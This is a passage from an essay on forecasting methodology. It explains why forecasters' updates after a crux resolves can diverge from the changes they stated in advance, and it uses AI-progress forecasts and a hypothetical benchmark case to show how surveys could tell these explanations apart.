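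Cruxes that somebody else wrote may also not match the concepts a forecaster uses. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that people build their views from different basic concepts, which it calls primitives. Arjun might treat governments' ability to cope with any crisis as a single thing, institutional competence, while Bernice thinks about each crisis separately. Questions about two different crises are then almost redundant for Arjun, but both matter to Bernice. Arjun could honestly say that either question would change his view a lot, but once one has resolved, the other gives him little reason to update. A researcher who checks him only on the later question will think that he failed to update as he said he would.

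People will also state large conditional changes for questions that did not come from anybody's reasoning. At a 2023 event that the same post describes, half the participants wrote cruxes for long-run questions such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts to judge these cruxes and others written by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative. The event was very small, and nobody checked whether the judges would have changed their forecasts as they said.

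The 2022 tournament gives weaker evidence of the same kind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. If people's forecasts had rested on the arguments they gave, good rebuttals should have changed some of those forecasts. But each side may have found the other's rebuttals poor.

A forecaster who named an idle crux is right not to move when it resolves. Her mistake was to put a number on it.

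### Changes that are larger or earlier than expected

When a forecaster fails to imagine an event beforehand, she moves further than she said she would. The laboratory volunteers who supposed a fact instead of learning it made this error. Among AI forecasters, the best example is the worried participants in the 2023 project who expected little from particular AI policies but lowered their forecasts when politicians took notice. The larger change is usually the reasonable one, since people who learned a fact gave more accurate answers than people who supposed it. A researcher can check whether the drama of the event caused the change by asking again some months later. If the change has faded without contrary news, the forecaster probably overreacted.

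This error can create a bias when only one outcome is dramatic. If Ruth's forecast would really rise to 50% after a yes, the law of total probability requires it to fall to 12.5% after a no. But nothing striking happens when a deadline passes, so it may fall only to the 15% she first implied. Her average forecast after resolution would then be 22%, two points above her current one.

A forecaster who updates before the test question resolves seems not to have moved, though updating early is not a mistake. The clearest case is the market for the stolen Louvre jewels, which jumped after the arrests and barely moved after the charges.

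But people also say "I had already updated" when they misremember. According to Collins, many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, and foxes did this less than hedgehogs. An expert who wrongly remembers expecting an event will see no reason to update when it happens. Only dated records of both p and q can show whether the forecast rose as the crux became more likely.

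### Other news and noise

Other news can hide a change or exaggerate it. Suppose that while Ruth waits for METR's result, unrelated disappointments lower everybody's forecasts by 0.3 in log-odds. After a yes, her forecast will be 33% instead of 40%, an update ratio of 0.69. After a no, it will be 12% instead of 15%, a ratio of 1.9. A crux that never affected her forecast gives a ratio near 0 after either result. The disappointments also move people who never thought Ruth's crux mattered, so a comparison group of such people can correct for them.

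The biosecurity panel that stayed at 0.3% after AI had matched expert virologists is a partial example, since AI companies had begun to add safeguards by then. Forecast dates for AI milestones can also move and then move back. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that three of the people behind *AI 2027* moved towards its own more conservative date for AI that outperforms the best human coders during 2025, and that two of them moved back early in 2026. A researcher who asked them only in April 2025 and April 2026 could have missed much of that movement.

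Noise matters most for people who give tiny probabilities. Blake, one of the 2023 sceptics, would go from 0.20% to 0.22% if an evaluator found the dangerous abilities. That is an implied change of 0.1 in log-odds, while the noise assumed earlier has a standard deviation of 0.5 at each survey. It would take about 430 people with Blake's numbers to distinguish a group that updated as stated from one that ignored the finding. Answering in round numbers makes this worse, as it would for Tom. Noise can explain an odd answer from one sceptic, but it should largely cancel out across a big panel.

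### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Size and direction of the gap | Does it differ between yes and no? | Does a substitute crux appear? | Has the reading of the question changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | Usually too small, sometimes too large | Yes, mostly after a yes, since a missed deadline leaves little to interpret | Not usually | Yes |
| Moved goalposts | Far too small | Yes, only after the unwelcome answer | Yes, often a harder one | No |
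| Never load-bearing | Ratio near 0 | No | Only if someone asks for one | No |
| Failure to imagine | Too large | Yes, larger after the dramatic answer | No | No, but the event feels more real |
| Change before resolution | Too small near resolution, about right from the day of naming | No | No | No |
| Other news | Either direction | Yes, one answer falls short and the other overshoots | No | No |
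| Noise | Either direction, worst for tiny probabilities | No | No | No |

Each crux resolves only one way, so a researcher needs several cruxes to use the yes-and-no column. To use the last two columns, the researcher needs the forecaster's own words, written down both before and after resolution.

### One small change, three explanations

Owen, a hypothetical forecaster, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. His crux is whether an AI model will score 90% by the end of 2027 on a benchmark of hard software and research tasks that a computer can mark. He thinks this is 25% likely and says he would raise his AGI forecast to 40% if it happened, which commits him to lowering it to 13.3% if it didn't. In 2027 a model scores 92%, but companies that use it report that it is weak at open-ended work, because it chooses poor projects and continues with plans that have stopped making sense. Owen raises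 his forecast only to 24%, which gives an update ratio of 0.24.

He may be reinterpreting. Suppose that when he said 40%, he thought a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being strong at open-ended work. He would then go to 52% if it was strong and 22% if it was weak, for a weighted average of 40%. After the companies' reports he is 93% sure that the model is weak, so he should be at about 24%, as he is. By the same reasoning, he should have gone to about 52%, a ratio of 1.5, if the reports had been good.

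The forecaster may instead be moving the goalposts, saying that the benchmark was too easy and that he will go to 40% when a model can complete month-long projects that nobody has defined for it. Or his 20% may never have depended on the benchmark. It may rest on a belief that companies take decades to adopt new technology, and he may have named a benchmark because the survey required something measurable.

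The survey could have separated these by asking four more questions at the start. The table gives the answers Owen might have written in each case.

| Question | Reinterpretation | Moved goalposts | Never load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if a model passes but is weak at open-ended work? | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| What if it passes and is strong at open-ended work? | 52% | 41% | 40% |
| Is there a harder test you would want to see first? | No, but I would look at its open-ended work | No | No |
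| Why 20%? (asked before anyone mentions benchmarks) | AI is poor at open-ended work | AI is improving slowly on hard tasks | Companies adopt technology slowly |

If Owen wrote 22% for a model that passes but is weak, he has kept his word. If he wrote 38%, he has not, and his new test contradicts his earlier answer that he didn't need a harder one. His answer to the question about his reasons shows whether the benchmark ever affected his forecast. Questions like these are practical to ask, because participants in METR's pilot survey explained in advance why they would discount a good score on RE-Bench.

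Regular surveys would help too. As scores rise and Owen comes to think a pass is 70% likely, his forecast should reach 32%. If the benchmark never affected his forecast, it will still be about 20%. If he is moving the goalposts, his forecast may rise to 32% and fall back when the model passes. If he is reinterpreting, it will fall back when he reads the companies' reports. When the score and the reports arrive in the same week, only his answers from the outset can distinguish moving the goalposts from reinterpreting.

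### Whether the conditional forecast was the mistake

Owen could also defend his small change by saying that his 24% is right and his 40% was wrong. He gave the 40% in about a minute, for a situation he had never seen, and the 24% after seeing the model, reading the reports and thinking about both. When two of a person's judgments conflict, they should keep the better-informed one. Conditioning requires him to move to 40% only if he still accepts that conditional forecast, and he can reject it if he now thinks it was careless.

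Conditional forecasts are often poor. In the 2023 project, the worried group's median forecast conditional on two AI disasters fell from 37% to 17% when its members spent an hour on it instead of ten minutes. The baseline forecast can also be wrong, as it may be for the expert who says 10% but whose conditional forecasts imply 13%.

The way researchers choose cruxes makes the stated changes in belief too large on average, even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose someone considers ten possible cruxes, each of which would really move her by 0.3 in log-odds, and her stated changes contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.77. If she names the crux with the largest stated change, she will state a change of about 1.07 on average but move by only 0.3, a ratio of 0.28. FRI chose its 2023 cruxes from about 250 ideas,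 so the stated changes for its highest-scoring questions are probably too large. Researchers can remove this bias by asking for the conditional forecasts again after they have chosen the questions, and using only the second set.

On this defence, p(yes) should have been 24% instead of 40%, but then the law of total probability implies that at least one of Owen's other numbers was wrong too. If we keep his 25% chance of a pass, either his original forecast should have been 16% instead of 20%, or his forecast after a failure should have been 18.7% instead of 13.3%. In the first case, he has risen from 16% to 24%, about half the change in log-odds that he predicted. In the second, the crux had only about 4% of the value of information he claimed for it, so it hardly mattered to his forecast.

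Honest mistakes should also not depend on whether the event supports the forecaster's view. If Tetlock's experts had only overestimated how informative the outcomes would be, they would have made about the same share of the prescribed change after successes as after failures. Foxes did, but hedgehogs made a much larger share after successes, which overestimation alone cannot explain.

A panel study could apply a similar test to many cruxes at once, as Dai and colleagues did with market prices before and after 2,088 crux resolutions. Researchers would ask an AI panel for p(yes) again after choosing the questions, then compare it with the forecast after resolution for every crux that resolved yes. If the errors were honest, forecasts within each group, the sceptics and the worried, would land above the stated numbers about as often as below them. Each group needs many unrelated cruxes, since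 one surprise can shift all its members together.

For a single forecaster, the simplest evidence is the timing of the correction. The participants who went from 37% to 17% revised while the question was still open, before anyone knew which number would be convenient. Suppose a researcher asks Owen for p(yes) every few months. If he lowers it on reflection in 2026, he can fairly say that the first number was a mistake. If he repeats 40% at every survey and calls it a mistake only in the week that a model passes, that defence is much less believable.
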